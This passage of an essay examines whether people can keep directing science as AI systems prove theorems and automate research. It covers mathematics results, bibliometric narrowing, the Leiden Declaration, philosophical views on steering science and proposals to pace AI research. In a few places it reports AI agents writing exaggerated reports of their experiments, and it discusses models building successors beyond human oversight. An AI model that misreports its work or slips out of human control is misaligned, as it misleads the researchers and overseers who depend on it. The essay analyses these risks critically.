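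Misleading reports can affect the direction of research because people choose the next question partly based on the last answer. A laboratory that believed these write-ups might have spent the following month extending a technique that did nothing. People can formally keep the choice of questions and still choose badly if the reports they get from machines are exaggerated.

The people who ran these tests chose the main question, so neither test shows whether an agent can recognise a question worth asking. Both also used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, although they had probably learned about the human method in training, and they still did not match it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming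 harder to measure. The tests are therefore better evidence of what agents found difficult in mid-2026 than of what they will find difficult in 2027.

### A 42-year-old question with a new answer

Machines have gone much further in mathematics, where a question can be exact and an answer easy to check. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems in which whole numbers do not always factorise uniquely. In ordinary arithmetic, 6 factorises into primes only as 2 × 3. If the system includes the square root of −5, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further.

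Each such system has a "class group", a finite set of objects that can be multiplied together and that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. For some members of the group, multiplying five copies of the same member together gives the group's version of 1. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average number of such members, across all the systems that come from square roots of negative numbers, would be exactly 2. They made the same prediction with any other odd prime in place of 5.

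According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn settled the case of 3 in 1971, but for 5, mathematicians could not even prove that the average had an upper limit. DeepMind's 191-page paper proves that the average is 2.

According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents called Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only human collaborator. The agents found the argument, but Cohen and Lenstra had decided what was worth counting and guessed the answer. Four decades of failed attempts had also shown that the question was hard and that number theorists cared about it.

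*谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that Google posted six papers on 25 November that Cogentic had produced from a statement of each problem, with no mathematician taking part. One improves a guarantee about how fast a computer can factor whole numbers, the first improvement since 1992. Another makes progress on a conjecture about networks that Frank Harary posed in 1964. The problems still came from mathematicians, although the system no longer needed their help to solve them.

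Mathematicians have accumulated many such questions, and machines are now answering them. If machines answer old conjectures faster than people pose good new ones, someone or something will have to supply more. A computer can produce endless new statements, but most will interest nobody. Picking out the few whose answers would change how people think about a subject is difficult, and a proof checker cannot help with that.

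Economists who study the subject often assume that people will keep choosing the questions. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast strong design aids such as AlphaFold with subtler tools for generating questions. They treat human judgement as indispensable for tasks that depend on context or trade-offs, especially where data are scarce. That may be a fair description of today's tools, but they assume it rather than test it.

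Researchers could test it more directly. A machine and a group of specialists could each propose ten questions in the same field, and other specialists could rank all twenty without knowing their source. Five years later, the researchers could see which questions had led to useful work. This later check would matter more than the first ranking, because the specialists might favour familiar questions over original ones. If the machine's questions did better on both, people would lose one of their best reasons for choosing the questions themselves, though they could still have others.

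### Questions that suit the tools

Scientists might keep choosing their own questions and still move research in a direction that none of them chose. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts. It found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total, and experts who checked a sample agreed closely with its classifications.

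To measure the range of topics, the researchers had another model turn each paper into a set of 768 coordinates, which place papers on similar subjects near one another. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. They call this distance the batch's "knowledge extent".

| Measure | Papers or scientists using AI, compared with others |
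|---|---|
| Range of topics in a batch of papers | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |
| Papers published per scientist each year | about 3 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist each year | nearly 5 times as many |
| Time before a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.3 years, against 8.7 |

The range was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI papers clustered around subjects with plenty of data. A subject's funding and the attention it had previously received made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry about questions for which data will always be scarce, such as how a natural phenomenon first arose.

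The lower rate of mutual citation suggests that people who follow up an AI paper pay less attention to one another's work. In a new field, researchers usually argue among themselves and develop the questions together. If they don't, two teams may also do nearly the same work without knowing it.

These results are weaker evidence about the direction of science than they first appear. Hao and colleagues compared papers that use AI with papers that do not, which does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it once did. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the rest could easily have kept covering the full range. Any specialised method would probably look narrow by this measure, since papers that use a radio telescope presumably cover less of physics than papers that don't. The measure also depends on the single most distant paper in each batch.

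Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused the differences. Ambitious scientists might be more likely both to use AI and to choose popular topics. Among scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI still published more and received more citations. This makes ambition a less likely explanation for the career benefits, but it doesn't settle whether ambition explains the choice of topics. The study leaves out mathematics and computer science, misses AI use not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract, and mostly covers older AI methods, though early data on language models show the same pattern.

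The career benefits are the best reason to expect the range of topics to narrow. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists spread evenly over 20 topics, five of which have abundant data. Each year, 5 per cent of the scientists on the other 15 topics move to one of these five, because AI will help them publish there. After ten years, each data-rich topic has about 110 scientists and each of the others has about 30. This distribution results from scientists making sensible choices about their own careers, without anyone having chosen it for the field.

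At that point, humans could still direct research in that field. A funding agency could reserve money for the neglected topics, or pay for instruments that collect new data about them. Hao and colleagues favour the second approach and want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of observations. Reviving the neglected topics would become harder if so many people left them that nobody remained to train newcomers. The teams behind AI papers already include about 31 per cent fewer junior scientists than other teams, and junior scientists learn to choose problems partly by working with people who choose them well.

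AI tools may also produce more questions than scientists can pursue. If AI speeds up thinking of hypotheses more than testing them, untested hypotheses will pile up. This could happen even as the range of topics narrows, because a laboratory could have many more hypotheses about the same few subjects.

A larger backlog of questions would make choosing among them more important and harder to do well. A biologist with five hypotheses and the money to test two can think carefully about all five. With 500 hypotheses, she would probably rely on a machine's ranking.

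In the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 정 (2026) writes that Hyunwoo Kwon, a mathematician doing a doctorate at Brown University, fears that researchers will come to talk mostly with machines and follow only the directions that language models suggest. Kwon also notes that students who ask a model for a solution usually see only one, although a problem may have several. A researcher can ask for others, but only if she suspects they exist.

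### When companies choose the problems

A few companies do much of the most powerful machine research in mathematics, with models that nobody outside can use. DeepMind produced its Cohen–Lenstra result with an internal version of Gemini 4, and the person who guided Claude to the Riemann proof worked for Anthropic. An outside mathematician may have a better idea of what such a model should work on but no access to it.

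The fullest response from mathematicians to this situation is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people then spent eight months writing it. They published it on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the field's world body. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

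The working group lists five values it wants to preserve. In the fifth, it says that mathematicians have long drawn strength from "the autonomous shaping of the direction of research" and of its methods. The group links this freedom to understanding, because people who have guided their own research gain the expert knowledge they need to pose significant new questions.

The fifth threat it describes is to this autonomy. The working group fears that researchers will prioritise questions because automated mathematics can handle them, and pay less attention to expert judgement of their deeper significance. Companies have much to offer a university department with a shrinking budget, so mathematicians may agree to work with them on unequal terms. Institutions may also start to reward the use of AI for its own sake when they hire and award funding. The working group describes the same drift that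 Hao and colleagues looked for in the natural sciences, but with companies adding to the pressure.

The working group also explains why companies want mathematics in particular. A program can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate and check vast numbers of problems and train its models on the results. The company hopes this training will also improve the models' reasoning about other subjects. Proving a famous theorem is good publicity too. By this account, a problem's appeal to a company has little to do with whether its solution would teach mathematicians anything.

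Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Google put its six Cogentic papers online without a press release or a blog post, and labelled the collection as not an official Google product. The companies' stated aims fit better with the point about training. Owen and Bye report that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. If improving AI is the main goal, other questions will tend to get machine time according to how much they help with it.

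Many of the declaration's recommendations concern credit, publication and honesty about the use of AI. Mathematicians should disclose their tools, cite the human work that an AI system drew on, and remain solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish. Their professional organisations should insist on peer review and might require a human description of the central argument in any machine proof. These measures would make results easier to trust and understand, but a company could follow all of them and still decide alone what its machines work on.

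Other recommendations would give mathematicians more control over direction:

- Funders should support public laboratories for automated mathematics that do not depend on industry for money or management.
- Governments should pay for public computing, so that researchers have an alternative to companies' systems.
- Mathematicians who work with companies should have legal help in negotiating the terms.
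- Individuals should consider whether keeping their values is worth a delay in getting results.

The public laboratories matter most for this purpose, because a mathematician who can run a strong model herself can choose her own questions for it. They would also be the most expensive, and a company with stronger machines might answer a laboratory's questions first. The recommendation to accept delay depends on nobody else hurrying, because a department that takes a year longer over a problem keeps its independence, but someone else may solve the problem first.

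The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but "no comparable role" in the corporate decisions that increasingly affect their subject.

### Mathematicians' objections and their disagreements

By September 2026 the tone had become more urgent. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that the statement came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Tao wrote that the medallists had not had time for the kind of wide consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration.

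The medallists object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. They compare famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses, which mathematicians use to judge how well they understand the surrounding mathematics. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

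Their argument shows that a problem can guide people's work as well as measure their progress, as Fermat's Last Theorem did for number theorists before Wiles proved it. If a machine gives the answer without usable ideas, people lose that guide. The same applies on a smaller scale to students. The medallists say they often suggest a problem to a student mainly to build the right skills. A company that solves the problem in an afternoon adds a minor theorem to mathematics but deprives the student of that training.

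However, companies have so far taken most of their targets from lists that mathematicians drew up, so they have changed who answers the questions and in what order, but not the questions themselves. Publicly available models also let more people choose questions. Tao has described how people who cannot check a proof have used AI to attack Erdős's problems, which no university department would have asked them to do. According to 정, Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, worries that people who try AI on many problems at once and publish the few results that work will cut off new growth in the subject.

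More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' statement within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the critical replies. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding or as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks that a "village of mathematicians" could interpret machines' work in the same way.

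This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about understanding, but it does not address the one about direction. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups chose their goal and divided the work among themselves. A village that interprets whatever a company's machine produces is more like Chiang's human scientists.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign the statement. Gowers (2026) begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* by recalling that, at about age 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem and tried to prove it. The theorem implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, 7, 19, 37, 61, then the differences between those, 12, 18, 24, which go up by 6 each time. By experimenting with higher powers, he found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers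 always leads to a constant, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He had started from a question somebody else posed in the seventeenth century and found a pattern he had not been looking for.

The story partly supports both sides. A famous unsolved problem drew a child into mathematics, as the medallists say such problems do. But Gowers learned a great deal from his attempt because he did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A child in 2036 could learn just as much from a problem that a machine had solved, if she could resist looking up the answer or did not mind that one existed.

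Gowers also belongs to a group that tries to influence the companies directly. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement, and Ulrike Tillmann, the vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. The members take no payment, publish their recommendations, and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics.

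The group has no power to make decisions at any company. It agreed to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of significant results that the company's internal model had already produced. Good advice could help considerably with understanding, for example by giving specialists time to write explanations before the release, but it comes too late to affect which questions the model worked on. The members could ask to be consulted before a company chooses its next problems, but the company could refuse.

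### If a company kept a finding secret

A company that chooses the questions can also decide who learns the answers. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring large whole numbers. The factoring method that Google posted in November does not threaten this cryptography because, as 杨 explains, it would not speed up the calculation on a real computer. If a company's unreleased model found a method that did, the company might tell its government, withhold the details, and advise everybody else to change their software.

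A bank could follow that advice without knowing what was wrong with its current system. This would be epistemic dependence on a large scale, but the chain of trust would still end with people if some of the company's researchers or the government's cryptographers understood the method. In that case, humanity as a whole would not have been demoted, even though nearly everyone would know only what a few people chose to tell them.

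The company would have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the method would help criminals and hostile governments read private messages while the weak algorithms were still in use. But secrecy would also stop most of the world's cryptographers from working on the obvious next questions, such as whether other algorithms shared the same weakness. Only the company and the government it had briefed could pursue those questions knowing everything the machine had found. They could let everyone else choose these questions again by publishing the method once the weak algorithms were out of use, but they would also decide when that point had been reached.

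## Can people direct research they do not understand?

A government could take the choice of research questions back from the companies and still choose badly if none of its staff understood the research. But people have often directed research they did not understand. In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Few members of Congress could have explained what physicists hoped to find with it, but they had reason enough to stop because they could see that its expected cost had more than doubled.

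Patients' groups have also started research. Around 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, began paying a small biotechnology company to look for drugs that act on the faulty protein behind the disease. US regulators approved the first of these drugs in 2012. Most of the families who raised the money had no training in protein chemistry. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and doctors together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a disease. Patients have tended to ask for research on exercise, therapy and daily care, while researchers have mostly run trials of drugs.

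All these people relied on others who did understand the research. Physicists testified to Congress on both sides. The foundation employed scientists who could tell whether the company's approach was plausible, and the alliance has specialists search the medical literature to check that a question is still open. These cases are good evidence that people can direct research they don't understand as long as some other human does, but much weaker evidence that they can direct research no human understands.

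### An older dispute about who should steer

Scientists and philosophers argued over the direction of research long before machines could do any of it. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, called for research to be planned. He thought British science was short of money, badly organised and too often used for profit and war. He wanted society to decide what it needed, such as better food or less disease, and to organise laboratories around those needs. Scientists would do much of the planning, because only they could say which lines of work might meet a need, and they would have to revise the plan as results came in.

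The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was the best-known opponent of planning. He wrote when pressure for coordination and control was growing in British science, as *Does Citizenship Matter in the Republic of Science?* (Antonowicz, Cantwell and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In *The Republic of science* (1962), Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each helper took a share of the pieces home, nobody would get far. A supervisor who gave orders would do little better, because nobody can foresee where the next piece will fit. The helpers work fastest if they sit at one table, watch one another, and look for the piece that the latest move has made possible. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in this way without anyone in charge, because each chooses a problem in light of what others have just found.

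Since nobody can judge all of science, Polanyi relied on overlapping expertise. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist some chemistry and a chemist some biology. These overlaps link the fields and keep their standards similar. Pielke (2026), in *The New Republic of Science*, describes the result as a self-governing community, independent of political oversight, in which peer review settles disputes. He notes that critics call this picture idealised. This arrangement also gives the public, who pay for much of the research, almost no say in it.

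The philosopher Philip Kitcher looked for a position between these two in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one that representatives of the whole public would reach after an ideal discussion. The representatives begin with whatever they want. Their preferences then change as scientists explain what they know, what they might find out and why it matters, and as the representatives learn about one another's needs. Once the representatives have agreed on aims, scientists estimate how likely each project is to serve them. Kitcher offers this discussion as a standard for judging how far real agendas fall short, and does not expect anyone to hold it in full.

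Bernal, Polanyi and Kitcher disagree about who should decide, but each of them needs people who understand the science. Without botanists, Bernal's planners could know that a country needed more wheat, but not whether to pay for work on soil, plant diseases or genetics. Polanyi's helpers could not see what each new puzzle piece made possible if a machine placed a thousand pieces a second. Kitcher's representatives would have no human tutors. Machines could take over the teaching and the estimates, and might do both very well, but the representatives could not check whether a tutor had described the options fairly.

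Polanyi's view is weakened most, because it relies on experts to decide as well as advise. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* applies the view to a future in which machines might produce a Nobel-worthy result every week. The essay defends peer review, replication and debate as how scientists decide what counts as knowledge. That is a reason to preserve the scientific community, but if its members reviewed work that none of them could follow, they would be following the procedures without judging the work.

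### What Botvinick and Gershman would keep for humans

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) brings together four groups of researchers with different views and lets each reply to the others. Two of the contributors, Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman, address what people should refuse to hand over to a machine that could do everything, a question the three writers above did not have to ask. They argue that humans should always choose the problems and that human understanding should remain the goal of basic science.

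Botvinick and Gershman argue that scientists choose problems by asking whether they are interesting, significant and timely, and that scientists' answers depend on their culture's values as well as on data. Those values change. For example, researchers no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or frame genetics in terms of eugenics, and they accept more limits on animal experiments. Botvinick and Gershman allow that a machine could share people's current values, but they object to letting it govern how those values develop. A machine researcher that reflected the psychiatry of 1950 would have proposed better treatments for homosexuality. It took protest and argument among people to show that homosexuality is not a disorder.

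Eric Schulz and his co-authors reply that this restriction is unnecessary. If an AI system had proved good at choosing fruitful topics, they would let it work on whatever topics it chose, within ethical and legal guidelines. They argue that scientists should take any help they can get, because they often cannot tell in advance which directions will succeed. Marco Marelli's group mostly agrees with Botvinick and Gershman that science must remain a human enterprise.

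Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that language models are tools for producing plausible text and are unfit to take part in scientific conversation at all, so they hardly consider what a very capable machine should be allowed to choose. The mathematics of 2026 showed that they underestimated what the models can do, but it does not affect their other argument, that science aims to understand the world and that producing more papers is not the same as progress.

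Botvinick and Gershman answer Schulz by appealing to accountability. They say humans are the only existing agents who control their own actions and voluntarily submit to rules about them, so holding a machine accountable would mean treating it as a person. They would welcome an AI scientist that found a better way to design nuclear reactors, but would be much less happy with one that said it would rather study something else or didn't feel like explaining its solution to a human.

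Schulz's test also needs someone to decide what counts as fruitful. A machine whose topics led to many papers and citations might pass even if it had steered scientists away from everything hard to publish. The test is most convincing where people have already chosen the aim and can measure success quickly.

However, Botvinick and Gershman show at most that people should keep the choice, not that they could. Their idea of timeliness includes whether scientists can study a problem with the methods they have, which nobody can judge without understanding those methods. People who had lost that understanding could still say which problems mattered to them, but they would have to ask the machines which ones were ready to be studied. By contrast, Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, want people to remain responsible for both understanding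 a result and judging its value.

### A veto without control

People could keep the formal power to choose research and still lose control over what happens. Suppose a machine presents 100 research proposals, of which 10 would serve human ends. The other 90 need not be dangerous, and most may be pointless. A human judge approves or rejects each proposal, and she is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds. She approves 9 of the 10 good proposals and mistakenly approves 9 of the other 90, so half of the 18 approved projects are good.

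| How often the judge is right | Good proposals she approves | Other proposals she approves | Share of approved proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 60% | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 10% |

A judge who is right about research proposals half the time does no better than chance. If she rejects 50 proposals and approves the rest, the approved set is no better than the original list. An inspector who checked only that a human had approved every project would find nothing wrong.

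Adding more judges may not solve the problem. If 41 judges were each right 60 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if they all read the same machine-written summaries, a misleading summary would probably mislead most of them.

The quality of the list can matter as much as the quality of the judge. If 50 of the 100 proposals had served human ends, half of those approved by coin toss would have been good, the same share as the 90 per cent judge achieved with the original list. If none had, even a perfect judge could only have rejected them all. So whoever writes the list decides what people can choose. If the therapy in Chiang's story never occurred to the metahumans, it would be missing from any list they wrote.

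People could add their own proposals or ask other systems to write competing lists. This would work best for gaps that somebody can name, such as a disease missing from the original list.

### Judging research by its results

People could leave the methods to machines and judge the results instead of judging proposals in advance, as patients already do with their treatments. A government could give more computing time to the systems whose earlier projects had reduced illness or made electricity cheaper. Voters already judge governments in much the same way, and few of them read the legislation. This is a good answer to the claim that people who cannot judge research cannot direct it, and it may be enough for much of medicine and engineering.

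Judging research by its results works less well when the results take a long time. Polanyi recalled that in January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what practical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein published it. Polanyi considered the atomic bomb, which exploded a few months later, to be the answer. A funding agency that judged physics by its uses would have given up on relativity decades earlier. If results take 20 years, an official with a 40-year career can learn from at most two rounds of decisions.

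People may also disagree about whether a project succeeded. Suppose machine researchers design a school curriculum that raises test scores but leaves pupils less curious. Whether it worked depends on what people want from schools and on how curiosity is measured. If machines also designed the measurements, people would be judging the machines by the machines' own figures, which can be flattering, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's test showed.

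People who approve research they do not understand may learn of a mistake too late to correct it. For example, researchers hope to use a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Anyone could count malaria cases afterwards, but if the change spread to another species, or removed an insect that other animals depended on, nobody could reverse it.

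Some research is dangerous if it succeeds. In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Biosecurity experts worried that the results would help someone start a pandemic, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The pause lasted about a year, but the two laboratories already had their results when it began. If a machine had proposed the same work in a list of 500 projects, only a reader who knew some virology could have spotted the danger in time.

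Kitcher gives an example of social harm from research into whether some groups of people are naturally less able than others. The evidence is likely to be ambiguous, and a prejudiced public is likely to treat it as confirmation. Kitcher argues that such research would then harm people who are already disadvantaged without adding to knowledge. To foresee this, someone has to know both how strong the evidence could be and how the public would receive it.

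### When the research is about AI itself

In most sciences, a badly chosen project wastes some money and ends. AI research is different because it produces the machines that will choose and carry out later research. If a model's priorities differ slightly from its makers' and it helps to design its successor, it may pass the difference on, and the successor may add to it. If, purely for illustration, each generation kept 90 per cent of what people intended and nobody noticed the loss, 53 per cent would be left after six generations.

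In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if one ever became necessary.

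The signatories also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. In June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

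Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone furthest in saying what the rules should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. At the end of November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Michael Parekh, an investor who writes a newsletter, summarises its five parts in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026):

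- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
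- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** Companies could not train or deploy a model above a set level of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models would build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". Humans would then no longer direct or understand AI research, the field from which such a loss could spread most to other fields. But Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development. He thinks it would be infeasible, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

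Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations remain before people lose control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days. He compares the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down slightly. He also rejects Amodei's reason for not adopting the longer wait alone, that competitors might not follow.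 He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get.

Other critics are more suspicious of the people making the proposal. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related point about Amodei's September essay. He agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, are more willing to believe the companies, and conclude that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are building.

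A company can have a selfish motive for a good proposal, so these suspicions do not show that the rules would fail, but they do give governments a reason to write the rules themselves. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported little eagerness in Washington to do so. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that month, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on slowing down.

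How much a wait would help people direct research depends mainly on what they could learn during it. Two weeks after the Riemann proof appeared, number theorists had its outline but not the reason for its central step, and a frontier model is probably harder to understand than a proof. Sixty or 90 days would be better, but more time would not help an agency whose staff could not tell a dangerous training plan from a safe one. Its power to block training would be like the veto of the judge who was right half the time. The embedded evaluators may matter more than the length of the wait, because with them some people outside the companies would know enough to use that power well.

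### Whether people could take direction back

When people try to take back the direction of research, stopping it is usually the easy part. Congress ended the Texas collider with a vote, but it could not have designed a better experiment. Many American physicists went to work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and helped discover the Higgs boson there in 2012. A legislature could likewise switch off machine researchers it distrusted, but the research would continue under human direction only if enough people still knew how to do it.

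Biologists once successfully paused and restarted their own research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. They could do this because few laboratories could do the experiments, and because the people in those laboratories understood the risks well enough to sort safe experiments from dangerous ones.

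A field's recovery time would depend on how many specialists it had left. If each specialist could fully train one new one every five years, and none retired, their number would double every five years. A field that had shrunk from 1,000 specialists to 500 would recover in five years, but one that had shrunk to 10 would need about 33. Machine teachers could speed this up, but people who were taking back control because they distrusted the machines might not want to learn from them.

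A field could protect itself at fairly low cost by keeping some researchers in practice at choosing projects. For example, a funding agency could reserve 5 per cent of its budget for projects that people choose without consulting a machine, and after ten years compare their results with those of projects that machines chose. The agency would learn how much it loses in results when people choose, and the researchers would keep the skill.

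If people depended on the results of research, they could find it hard to take back direction of it, even in a field with plenty of specialists. A health service that relied on machine researchers for new antibiotics could not safely go several years without their work, because bacteria would keep evolving resistance. The health minister would still have the power to stop the machines but would not dare to use it. If gradual disempowerment had also weakened people's influence over the government, they might not be able to make the minister try to take back direction.

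Governments might also act too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that unless companies and governments prepare in advance to slow AI development, they will fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This is a good defence of the AI employees' modest request, since nobody could negotiate and test an international system for slowing research during an emergency.

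### Public computing and public choice

Researchers who can still choose good questions also need access to machines that can work on them. The Leiden Declaration recommended public computing for mathematicians. The number theorist Dimitris Koukoulopoulos has since extended the idea to all of science in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), which proposes that governments pay for frontier AI systems for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access. Those who needed teams of AI agents or a lot of computing would have to apply, as astronomers do for time on a telescope.

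Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons not to leave such systems to a few companies. Some research uses confidential data. Scientists' prompts contain unpublished ideas, which a company's systems might later reproduce. Competition rewards companies for fast and spectacular results more than for careful explanation. And access is unequal, since OpenAI obtained its Navier–Stokes result with an internal model that no outsider could use.

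He illustrates the effect on young researchers with Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on gaps between prime numbers that nobody had improved for more than a decade. Others beat her result within days with the help of AI. Public computing would have given her similar tools, but it would not have prevented others from beating her result.

According to *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Boudou and McKeon found that extra public computing let researchers "study less popular and newer topics" and broaden their projects. If public access to AI systems has the same effect, it could counteract the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among papers that use AI.

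In 2024, as Science Business reported, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a "CERN for AI" because they worried that private companies dominated AI research. The United States has a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource, one of several public schemes that Lawfare describes.

Koukoulopoulos thinks governments now have the money to go further. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, half of which could go to public supercomputers. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion for as many as seven large AI computing centres, and expects to attract at least €20 billion more. Private charity is on a smaller scale, such as the $15 million the Simons Foundation (2026) announced in October to help mathematicians adapt to AI.

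Koukoulopoulos accepts that public systems would not stop companies from pursuing scientific results. Public ownership would not restore understanding either. A government-owned machine could write the same list of 100 proposals, and an official who could not judge them would have no more control than before.

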